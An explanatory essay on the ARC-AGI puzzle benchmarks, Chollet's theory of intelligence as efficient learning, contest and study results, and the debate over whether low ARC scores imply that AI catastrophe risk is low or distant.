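# ARC-AGI and the argument that AI is too limited to be dangerous

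## What the ARC tests ask, and how low scores became an argument about risk

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. They test how well a system handles problems it has never met before, so they require almost no knowledge, and most people find them easy. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and later renamed it ARC-AGI to distinguish it from other AI tests with similar names. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a disputed term that roughly means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet started with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests and offers prize money for beating them. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), use static puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 (2026)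 uses small interactive games without instructions.

AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts the best competition score at 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024. Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 came only in early 2026. While scores were low, some readers reasoned that if the most advanced systems failed at something a child can do, then perhaps machines able to threaten humanity were a long way off and worrying about them was premature.

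### A puzzle from start to finish

An ARC-AGI-1 task begins with a few pairs of grids, typically three. Each pair consists of an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Real grids can be as large as 30 rows by 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Take an invented task on grids of four by four, where a dot is an empty cell, R is a red cell and B is a blue one:

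```
             input        output

Example 1    . R . .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             . . . .      . R . .

Example 2    . . . .      . . . .
             B . . .      . . . .
             . . R .      . . . .
             . . . .      B . R .

Example 3    . . R .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             . . B .      . . R .
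             . . . .      . . B .
```

Several rules fit the first example. The red cell might move down three rows, the whole grid might flip upside down, or the cell might fall to the bottom of the grid. Of these, only falling fits Example 2. The blue cell has only two rows beneath it, so it cannot move down three, and a flip would leave both coloured cells in the middle of the grid. Example 3 shows what happens when two cells share a column. The lower one lands first, and the upper one comes to rest on top of it.

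Now comes the new input, with the answer the test-taker must produce:

```
             input        required answer

Test         R . . B      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             B . . .      R . . .
             . R . .      B R . B
```

The red cell in the first column lands on the blue one. The red cell in the second column is already on the floor, so it stays there. The blue cell in the last column drops three rows.

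Many real ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have a single rule of about this kind; Chollet and colleagues give "objects fall down" as an example. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format, but its tasks combine rules that interact. In one task, the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into a hole of the same shape. In both versions, every task has its own rules, so working out the falling cells would help little with the next puzzle.

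### Core knowledge, hidden tasks and scoring

Solving the invented puzzle requires knowing that a coloured cell stays the same object as it moves, that objects fall, and that they stop when they hit something. These ideas belong to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, the basic notions that children are born with or pick up very early. For ARC, these include objects, counting, simple geometry, symmetry, and the idea that some things act with a goal. The puzzles involve no language and no facts about history or culture.

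ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives two reasons for this restriction. One is fairness, since a question in English would penalise a system that had never trained on English text, and also a person who spoke only Japanese. The other is that if developers can load a system with specialised knowledge that people lack, a good score may reflect the developers' cleverness more than the system's ability to learn. In the podcast interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024), with Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, certainly possess core knowledge. He thought they failed the puzzles because each one was unfamiliar.

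The puzzles stay unfamiliar only if they are kept secret, because a developer could train a system on any puzzle that appears online. ARC Prize therefore divides its tasks into sets with different levels of access.

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize, which also sends them to commercial models under test |
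| Private | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize only |

The training tasks introduce the format and the core knowledge. ARC Prize (2025) describes those for ARC-AGI-2 as ranging from very easy to very difficult. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) explains why another set is called "semi-private". A company's model usually runs on the company's own servers, so anyone testing it has to send the puzzles there, where they might leak. The private set avoids this risk because competition entries run on a machine with no internet access. Even so, Chollet and colleagues later worried about the original 100 private tasks, because four competitions had used them and given out an estimated 10,000 scores, and each score gives a small hint about which changes to a program help.

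The solver builds the output grid from scratch, including its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right. In the invented puzzle, a solver who put the blue cell on top of the red one in the first column would get 14 of the 16 cells right and score zero. The 2019 rules allowed three tries at each test input, and ARC Prize now allows two. A score of 30% means that a system got about 30 tasks in 100 exactly right, but it doesn't measure how close the system came on the other 70.

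The ARC tasks are "easy for humans" in the sense that some ordinary people can solve each one, but a typical person does not solve them all. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, but that figure came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and Patel doubted that they were typical of humanity. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public in person and kept only the tasks that at least two of them could solve. About three quarters of human attempts at those tasks succeeded.

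### Intelligence as efficient learning

The puzzles are based on a theory that Chollet (2019) set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing by testing skill at particular tasks, because a developer can produce skill by writing knowledge into a program or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. A program that had stored the answer to every puzzle would score 100% without working anything out. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new situations differed from the ones it learned from.

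His formula is long, but he also gives its core in a schematic form, which comes to this:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Skill is the system's level of performance. The other three terms come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Priors are the part of a task's solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the new, relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the shortest possible summary of the training examples leaves unexplained. It is close to zero when the test repeats the training, and a system then gets almost no credit however well it performs. The full version also weights each task and averages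 over the possible courses of training.

For example, suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. The first has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.15, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 2. The second has priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.6, so its result is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 0.5. An ordinary test would rank them equal, but by Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

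Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. ARC's designers work around this by trying to limit priors to core knowledge and experience to a handful of examples, and by giving each task a new rule to make generalization difficult. If these conditions hold, the percentage of tasks solved can stand in for the formula. They may not hold for a system that has practised on millions of similar puzzles, and Chollet conceded to Patel that this sort of brute force might work. He had already noted in his 2019 paper that ARC had no numerical measure of generalization difficulty, and that nobody had yet established whether a good score predicted good performance at anything else.

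In the same paper, Chollet argued that general intelligence comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks, which for ARC is the range that people can handle. Not everyone accepts that efficient learning is the whole of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that such a broad idea reduces to a single kind of efficiency, but grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

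### What counts as AGI

Chollet's measure leads to a definition of AGI based on the process of learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes it slightly differently, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A popular alternative defines AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, however it acquired its skills. ARC Prize considers this a useful goal but a mistaken measure of intelligence because, as Chollet argued in 2019, enough training data can produce skills without the ability to learn new ones.

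A system could meet one definition without meeting the other, and Patel pressed Chollet on this. He asked Chollet to suppose that a company records the screens of all its remote workers, trains a model on the recordings and uses it to replace them all, and that the model goes on to generate trillions of dollars of economic activity. Chollet answered that this would still be memorization. He said that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the work does not change, but "automation is not the same as intelligence". Such a model would come close to AGI by the economic definition but would not qualify by Chollet's. Conversely, a machine that learned as quickly as a person but cost a fortune to run would meet Chollet's definition and might do hardly any of the world's work.

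Chollet did not expect the remote-work case to arise soon. He thought that most people's days are full of situations they have not prepared for, and he predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. He therefore saw machines' difficulty with novelty as also a practical limit on what they could do in the economy. JWS (2024), a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* that the two men were partly talking past each other, because Patel had outcomes in mind and Chollet had a process. JWS added that AI could conceivably transform society without clearly meeting a standard of generality.

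### From a score to a conclusion about danger

The argument that links ARC to risk has three steps.

1. A low ARC score shows that a system lacks general intelligence.
2. If the leading systems lack general intelligence, AGI is far off.
3. If AGI is far off, the risk of a catastrophe from AI is low, or at least not urgent.

The first step in the argument is a claim about what the test measures. Chollet and colleagues, who run the test, attributed the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 to a lack of progress towards AGI itself. In their account, researchers built ever larger models trained on ever more data between 2020 and early 2024, and these models gained skill at particular tasks but hardly became more general.

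The second step goes from the limits of present systems to a prediction about timing, and it needs a further assumption about how machines might gain the missing ability. If bigger models and more data could supply it, a low score would be little evidence of a long wait, because developers were already adding both. But if it requires a new idea, nobody can say when that idea will come. Chollet took the latter view. He told Patel that scaling up deep learning, the method behind LLMs, would keep producing improvements but would not lead to AGI. "Far off" can mean quite different things, though. In the discussion below JWS's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that Chollet's own forecast for AGI was between 2038 and 2048.

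The third step moves from when AGI might arrive to how dangerous AI is. The catastrophes at issue include existential ones, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The step assumes that a disaster on this scale would require AGI, and that a distant danger warrants less effort now. JWS drew a conclusion of this kind in 2024, writing that if Chollet was right, work on AI safety was probably not overwhelmingly valuable.

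Many people accepted the first step of the argument but not the third. Some rejected the second step. Patel reported that many believers in scaling agreed that LLMs couldn't adapt on the spot, but expected developers to add that ability without much trouble. Byrnes accepted more of Chollet's argument. He too thought that LLMs would probably stop short of AGI, but he still considered AI safety work overwhelmingly valuable because he expected AGI to arrive eventually by some other route.

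## The case that low scores revealed a missing ability

The claim that low ARC scores showed a lack of general intelligence was strongest in mid-2024. By then LLMs did well on most other tests but badly on ARC-AGI-1, where a small, specialised model had the best score. Chollet explained the claim in full to Patel that June, saying that people who expected larger LLMs to become generally intelligent were "confusing skill and intelligence".

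### Fetching a program and building one

Chollet described an LLM as an "interpolative memory". Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model fits a huge body of text, much as a statistician fits a curve to points on a graph. The curve gives sensible values between the points, so a model can answer questions that resemble its training data without matching any of it exactly, but the values may be badly wrong far from the points. More data and a larger model extend the region that the curve covers. Chollet agreed that this makes a model more skilful and useful, but denied that it makes the model more intelligent.

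According to Chollet, LLMs store facts and also small programs for solving familiar kinds of problems. People use the word "reasoning" both for fetching such a program and putting in new values, and for building a new program from pieces of old ones when nothing in memory fits. He thought LLMs were good at fetching programs and very poor at building them.

Patel tested this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which the leading models scored about 95%. One problem describes a class of 30 students, of whom one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, and asks how many are some other age. The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3, or 11. Patel thought a model had to reason about fractions to solve it. Chollet called GSM8K "a memorization benchmark", because a model that has seen enough of these problems needs only the right template. He offered a clearer case, the Caesar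 cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said, without giving figures, that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A system that had grasped the general method would find nine no harder than three.

ARC mattered so much to him because each task can be solved with a very simple Python program, but the solver has to create that program rather than retrieve a stored one. He argued that if LLMs could build even simple new programs, they should be able to solve ARC.

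As a counterexample, Patel cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after Google gave it a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. This is a weak reply, since training sets are so large that almost any success can be attributed to a template nobody has found. Patel also complained of a double standard, because nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has "memorized" algebra. Chollet conceded that school learning is mostly memorization, that people constantly mix memory with reasoning, and that LLMs generalize to some degree because they have to compress what they learn. He maintained only that their generalization was "local", meaning that it didn't reach far from the training data.

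### Why more training data would not be enough

Patel asked why a model would need to handle new situations if its training covered every situation it would ever face. Chollet answered that no training set could do this, because the space of possible tasks is infinite and even millions of examples cover practically none of it. He added that the world keeps changing, and nobody can collect data on situations that don't exist yet.

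He supported the point with an example from evolution. Many insects get by on behaviour fixed by their genes. He argued that people would have evolved a fixed program too if their environment had been stable enough. Instead, people start life with little knowledge and a strong ability to learn. He also argued that a self-driving car that could drive in the San Francisco Bay Area could not drive in London, where people drive on the left, without new training.

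Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. Patel asked whether LLMs would be on track for AGI if one scored 80% on ARC within a year. "Quite possibly, yes", Chollet said, provided that nobody had trained it on material designed to anticipate the test, by which he meant the brute-force practice on similar puzzles that he admitted might work. Even a fair solution would be a milestone on the way to AGI, but not necessarily AGI itself.

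This made his position easier to test than most views about machine intelligence, though the proviso left room to dispute what counted as anticipating the test. That question became relevant six months later, when OpenAI's o3 scored above 80%.

### The contest record, 2020 to mid-2024

The first public contest ran for three months in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and drew 914 teams. The winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks without using an LLM. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) describes how it worked. The program's author wrote 142 operations on grids by hand, such as rotating a grid, splitting it into objects, or picking out the object with the most coloured cells. For each task, the program searched for a chain of operations that turned every example input into its output, then applied that chain to the test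 input. This method, called program search, needs only a few examples, but the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length.

The runner-up used 50 operations and scored 19%, and the two programs combined scored about 31%. People also tried GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, on the public tasks that year. Chollet said it scored zero.

The winner wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." Much of the relevant insight lay in the choice of the 142 operations, which he made himself.

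By mid-2024 the lead had passed to Jack Cole, whose team, MindsAI, reached about 35% with a language model of 240 million weights. Patel put the leading commercial models at about a thousand times that size. Cole's method was test-time training, which means adjusting a model's weights on the examples of the very task it is facing. Chollet and colleagues describe the general technique and MindsAI's version of it, which went roughly as follows:

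1. The team took an existing small language model and trained it on ARC-style puzzles, both public ones and a very large number that a computer had generated. Chollet spoke of millions.
2. When a hidden task arrived, the program took its few example pairs and made altered copies of them. In the falling-cells puzzle, for instance, it could change red to green throughout, or mirror every grid from left to right, and the cells would still fall.
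3. It then trained the model further on these pairs. The examples come with their outputs, so the program could compare the model's attempts with the right answers and adjust the weights to reduce the errors. It never needed the answer to the test input.
4. The adapted model produced the output for the test input. Each task got its own version of the model.

Chollet told Patel that Cole's method scored only 1 or 2% without the training at test time, which he thought supported his view. An ordinary LLM's weights are fixed once its developers finish training it, so they do not change when it reads a new puzzle. Cole's model had practised on millions of puzzles and still failed almost completely until it could train on the puzzle it was trying to solve. Chollet regarded this extra training as a way of building a program. The winner in 2020 had combined a few handwritten operations into long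 chains, while Cole's method made shallow combinations of millions of pieces learned in training. Chollet expected the best solutions to fall between the two. He also thought that 35% was less impressive than it looked, because a five-year-old who had never seen such a puzzle could solve more than half of them.

The result also fits a less sceptical reading. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) defines deep learning as a neural network together with the procedure that adjusts its weights. By that definition, a model that keeps adjusting its weights during the test is still doing deep learning, and Cole had supplied the missing ability with familiar tools. His score is therefore good evidence that his frozen model lacked something, but not that deep learning could never provide it. The figure of 1 or 2% also comes from one very small model, so it doesn't show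 how a far larger frozen model would do.

### Testing one concept in many ways

A solver can get a single ARC task right by luck or by a trick, so Moskvichev and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute built ConceptARC, a set of easier tasks in the same format. It follows a long line of abstraction tests, including Bongard problems, in which the solver looks at two groups of pictures and must say what idea separates them, for example large versus small. ConceptARC covers 16 ideas, with ten tasks for each and three test inputs per task, for 480 in all. The researchers reasoned that a solver who really understands "inside and outside" should manage nearly all the tasks built on it, however different they look.

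They gave the tasks to 415 people, the two leading programs from 2020 and GPT-4, and allowed three guesses at each test input. GPT-4 received the grids as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

| Concept | People | 2020 winner | 2020 runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Above and below | 90% | 70% | 33% | 23% |
| Extract objects | 86% | 43% | 43% | 3% |
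| Order | 83% | 27% | 23% | 27% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |
| Average of all 16 | 91% | 51% | 28% | 19% |

The researchers excluded 67 people who failed very simple tasks or gave nonsensical explanations, so the human average comes from people who were making an effort. Even so, the gap is large, and people and programs made different kinds of errors. People's wrong answers tended to be nearly right. One participant copied an object to the right place but wrongly deleted the original, while the winning program's answer to the same task showed no sign of copying. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that the machines had failed to form the abstractions that ARC was meant to test.

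The table also gives reason to be cautious about high scores. The program with 142 handwritten operations did far better than GPT-4, but hardly anyone would consider it more generally intelligent.

Two years later, the scores had changed. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Moskvichev and Mitchell, tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 test inputs. These reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. With the grids as text and a single attempt, o3 got up to 77% right. People, who saw pictures, got 73% on their first attempt. To examine how the models reached their answers, the researchers also had them state the rule they had found and judged whether it used the intended idea.

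In one task the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and delete the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so this rule fitted every example only by accident. It gave the wrong answer on the test input. In other tasks such rules happened to give the right answer. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

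The comparison between people and o3 isn't perfectly even, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and nobody has checked whether people given rows of numbers would rely on the same accidental patterns. The result supports the sceptics' suspicion that a right answer can come from the wrong idea. But most of o3's correct answers came with the intended rule, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models hardly abstract at all.

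A larger follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), also offers some support to each side. It generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test inputs each and tested models whose weights anyone can download, all much weaker than the best commercial ones. The top model got 63% of the test inputs right but solved all ten inputs on fewer than 24% of the tasks, so it often failed to apply a rule consistently. But in the models' internal states, tasks clustered by the operation involved, such as moving or recolouring an object, even where the tasks looked quite different. This suggests that the models had formed stable abstractions of those operations.

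### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers had a similar argument about puzzles that use letters instead of grids. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most problems of this type, and concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy without special training.

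Such puzzles may resemble text that the model has seen. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) proposed a general check for this, which is to change a background assumption but keep the reasoning the same, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9. A system with a general method should do about as well as before, but one that relies on familiar patterns should do worse.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, applied the idea to letters. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed people and models the new order. When *e* and *m* trade places, for example, *m* follows *d* and *e* follows *l*. So if *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right,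 GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. The models had not simply misunderstood the set-up, since GPT-4 was almost always right when asked which letter came next in an altered alphabet.

Webb's group had a reply ready by April 2024 and published it the following year. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that GPT-4 was failing at counting. They said the problems require working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 got about 22% right on a thoroughly shuffled alphabet. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code only to look up positions. When the researchers told it not to run code, its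 score fell back to about 22%.

Lewis and Mitchell disputed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They pointed out that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, which GPT-4 had shown it could tell. They also reported a new test that used small tables of digits with one entry missing. When the gap was in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81% and people scored 72%. When the gap was in a random place, people scored 77% but GPT-4 fell to 48%, a drop that trouble with counting letters can't explain.

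On balance, this exchange suggests that the GPT models of 2022 and 2023 were more brittle than people. It also shows that a system can fail a new task because of one narrow weakness, which a simple tool may be enough to get round.

### Why easy puzzles seemed to reveal more than hard exams

Other researchers drew much more optimistic conclusions from the same models. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) note that a Microsoft team thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The sceptics had to explain why failure on a child's puzzle should outweigh success on far harder material.

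Some invented numbers illustrate their reasoning. Suppose a system able to reason would pass a certain exam 95% of the time, and a system with only a vast memory would pass it 90% of the time. A pass is then almost no evidence of which kind of system took the exam. Now suppose that on a simple but unfamiliar puzzle, the reasoner succeeds 85% of the time and the memorizer 5%. The memorizer is more than six times as likely to fail (95% against 15%). The puzzle has to be easy as well as new, because a reasoner might well fail a difficult one, and failure would then be weak evidence of which system took the test.

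Chollet discounted improvement on familiar questions for a related reason. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of one of his talks, he attributed LLMs' apparent progress in their weak areas to brittle fixes by human annotators. Such a fix gives a model one more stored answer to a notorious question.

This reasoning's weak point is its assumption that a system able to reason would rarely fail. If some unrelated difficulty made such a system fail 80% of the time, it would fail almost as often as a memorizer. Webb and colleagues thought that counting was such a difficulty in the letter puzzles, and Patel suggested that reading a grid as a string of numbers might be one in ARC. Chollet replied that LLMs could read the grids perfectly well, because after training on some ARC tasks they could solve small variations of them. In his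 view, unfamiliarity was therefore the only obstacle.

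## From a missing ability to little danger: the argument and its critics

In 2024, Chollet argued that LLMs lacked an ability that no amount of extra text or computing power would supply. Whether people could worry less about AI if he was right is a separate question. JWS made the clearest attempt to argue that they could in a June 2024 essay, concluding that AI safety work would then probably not be "overwhelmingly valuable".

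JWS worded the claim for an audience of effective altruists, who try to work out where money or effort will do the most good. Many of them had come to rank AI safety above almost everything else, and JWS was arguing against that ranking. This claim is weaker than saying that AI is safe, because someone could accept it and still want plenty of people to work on AI safety. JWS also warned readers that the essay might well be wrong.

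### Why AI safety might matter less if Chollet is right

Part of the argument is about time. JWS doubted that AGI was close, and so doubted that preventing an AI catastrophe was the most important work anyone could do. JWS had the impression that many people in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles expected AGI within five years, which would make safety work extremely urgent. If AGI is further away, the work is less urgent, and people closer to its arrival will know more about the systems they have to make safe.

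JWS also thought that safety work would achieve less if AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, because researchers would know very little about what they are preparing for. They might, for example, become very good at checking the reasoning that LLMs write out, and then find that AGI doesn't produce any written reasoning to check. JWS called this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning uncertainty so deep that nobody can sensibly put probabilities on the outcomes. Effective altruists often compare causes by their importance, their neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and their tractability (how much difference extra work would make). JWS thought that only people who believe scale is enough can reduce the uncertainty far enough to compare AI safety with other causes.

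The rest of the argument is about whom to trust. JWS complained that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, had not considered what would follow if Chollet was right. The main example was a forecasting model by Tom Davidson, a researcher there, which JWS said assumed the point in dispute, that existing methods would reach AGI with enough scale. If that assumption was wrong, JWS argued, its supporters should lose influence and the movement should reconsider how it divided money between AI safety and other causes.

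Some commenters thought this was unfair. One replied that Davidson's model assumed much less than JWS suggested, since it allowed for many small improvements in algorithms that add up to a large one. The commenter granted that the model left out sudden breakthroughs. Another pointed out that believers in scale had so far predicted the performance of large models better than their critics had. A forecaster's mistake about LLMs matters mainly to people who worried only because the forecaster did, and it is no evidence that AGI would be harmless.

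The point about tractability is the most substantial of the three because it would apply even if AGI were close. But it depends on the assumption that nobody can prepare for a machine without knowing how it will work, which Byrnes disputed.

### Chollet's separate argument about runaway AI

Before he published ARC, Chollet had argued against a well-known disaster scenario called the "intelligence explosion". In this scenario, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines far surpass people. Chollet responded to the idea in a November 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". According to the summary on his website, the idea comes from a misunderstanding of both intelligence and self-improving systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the scenario's best-known proponents, quoted the essay at length and answered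 it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, because it is adapted to a body with hands and a moving head. Improving a brain without changing its surroundings would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, and that civilization, with its books, computers and institutions, does most of our problem-solving.

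He also thought that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. He considered scientific progress roughly linear, even though science uses its own results to do better science. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he agreed that one can speed up any problem-solving process, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

The argument in Chollet's essay doesn't depend on an ability that LLMs lack. If he is right about bottlenecks, they would slow down a machine with a perfect ARC score just as they would one that scored zero. The essay is about what happens after machines match people, whereas a low ARC score is supposed to show that they haven't yet. A change in scores therefore gives someone who finds the essay reassuring no reason to feel more or less reassured.

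Yudkowsky answered most of these points by asking why they didn't also rule out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, and even the cleverest never built a rocket, but people still walked on the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it. On bottlenecks, he imagined AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be dramatic. He argued that a process can have limits and still be dangerous, giving the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite.

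Go is a rather favourable example for Yudkowsky. It has fixed rules, and a program can play against itself any number of times, while a scientist may have to wait months for an experiment. Yudkowsky saw no sharp division between the two kinds of problem, but he said he was only testing Chollet's arguments, not trying to prove that an intelligence explosion would happen. More importantly for the question of risk, he argued that a catastrophe doesn't require one. People have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and he thought a similar gap between people and machines with other aims would be a legitimate concern, whatever it was called.

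The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals had great influence, and he disliked talk of computers as a new species. But he thought scientific progress was accelerating, because scientists use each advance to make the next. He wrote that he was "with the alarmists" on whether to worry about powerful technology that its makers can't fully predict.

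Chollet had different worries about AI. His website summarises a 2018 essay, "What Worries Me About AI", as advice not to use AI to manipulate people, but to give them tools for controlling their own lives. He also told Patel that ARC was meant to speed up progress towards AGI. JWS took this as a wish to get research back on track after its detour into LLMs, but added that anyone looking for a route to AGI has to face the AI researcher Stuart Russell's question of what happens if they succeed. Chollet doubted that LLMs would become AGI and that AGI would escape its makers' control, but neither doubt is the same as claiming that a low ARC score makes a catastrophe unlikely.

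### Mitchell, Knoop and the politics of regulation

People who doubt both LLMs and AI catastrophe don't necessarily derive one doubt from the other. JWS recommended the work of Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind ConceptARC, and called her "a noted critic of AI x-risk" (existential risk). But the ConceptARC results are about whether machines form abstractions, and her scepticism about risk may have quite different grounds.

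Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, came closer to linking the two. In Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a podcast from July 2024, he described the disaster people expect from superintelligence as a "mythical story". He said people had reasoned their way to it without empirical evidence, and that good policy has to start from what AI systems can and can't do. He expected AGI to arrive through a series of small improvements, which would give regulators time to assess each one.

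A month earlier, another podcast, No Priors, had described its episode *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI* as covering why LLMs would not reach AGI and why it is "dangerous to regulate AGI before discovering its full potential". The quoted phrase is the programme's, but it fits what Knoop told Sequoia.

In September 2024 Knoop signed an *Open Letter* asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. The letter objected that the bill would stifle open-source AI, discourage investment and hurt small companies. It called for regulation based on evidence, much as Knoop had done, but did not mention ARC or the distance to AGI. Knoop signed without adding a personal message, but another of the 228 signatories wrote in one that nothing like real artificial intelligence was likely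 in the next hundred years.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2025) took a different position in its own policy advice, which it sent to the White House in March 2025 as recommendations for the AI Action Plan. It asked the government to promote American standards for measuring AI, set up a federal testing centre, and support independent organisations that design tests. It also proposed joint working groups on subjects including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The foundation distinguished tests of real-world capabilities from tests of the ability to generalize, and said the government needed a variety of both. That July it announced that the final plan included all three recommendations.

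ARC Prize asked for separate work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which suggests it did not think a low score on its own puzzles settled the question of danger. In its advice, the ability to generalize is one of several things worth measuring. Knoop's remarks are less cautious, but even they amount to the view that lawmakers should respond to observed abilities. That policy protects people only if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for lawmakers to notice them in time.

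### Byrnes: LLMs will fall short, and the danger remains

Byrnes explained in April 2023, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, why his doubts about LLMs did not reassure him. He used "LLM plateau-ist" to mean someone who thinks LLMs will stop improving before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. He considered it obvious that some kind of transformative AI would come eventually, since engineers should one day be able to run brain-like algorithms on computer chips. Such a machine could be as insightful as any person, think a hundred times faster and exist in trillions of copies.

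Byrnes answered "No no no, a million times no" to the question of whether a plateau would prove that worries about AI catastrophe were mistaken. People had been making the case for worry long before LLMs existed, so it could hardly depend on them. He said he would be slightly less worried if he thought LLMs alone could become transformative AI, because he expected whatever came instead to be harder to make safe.

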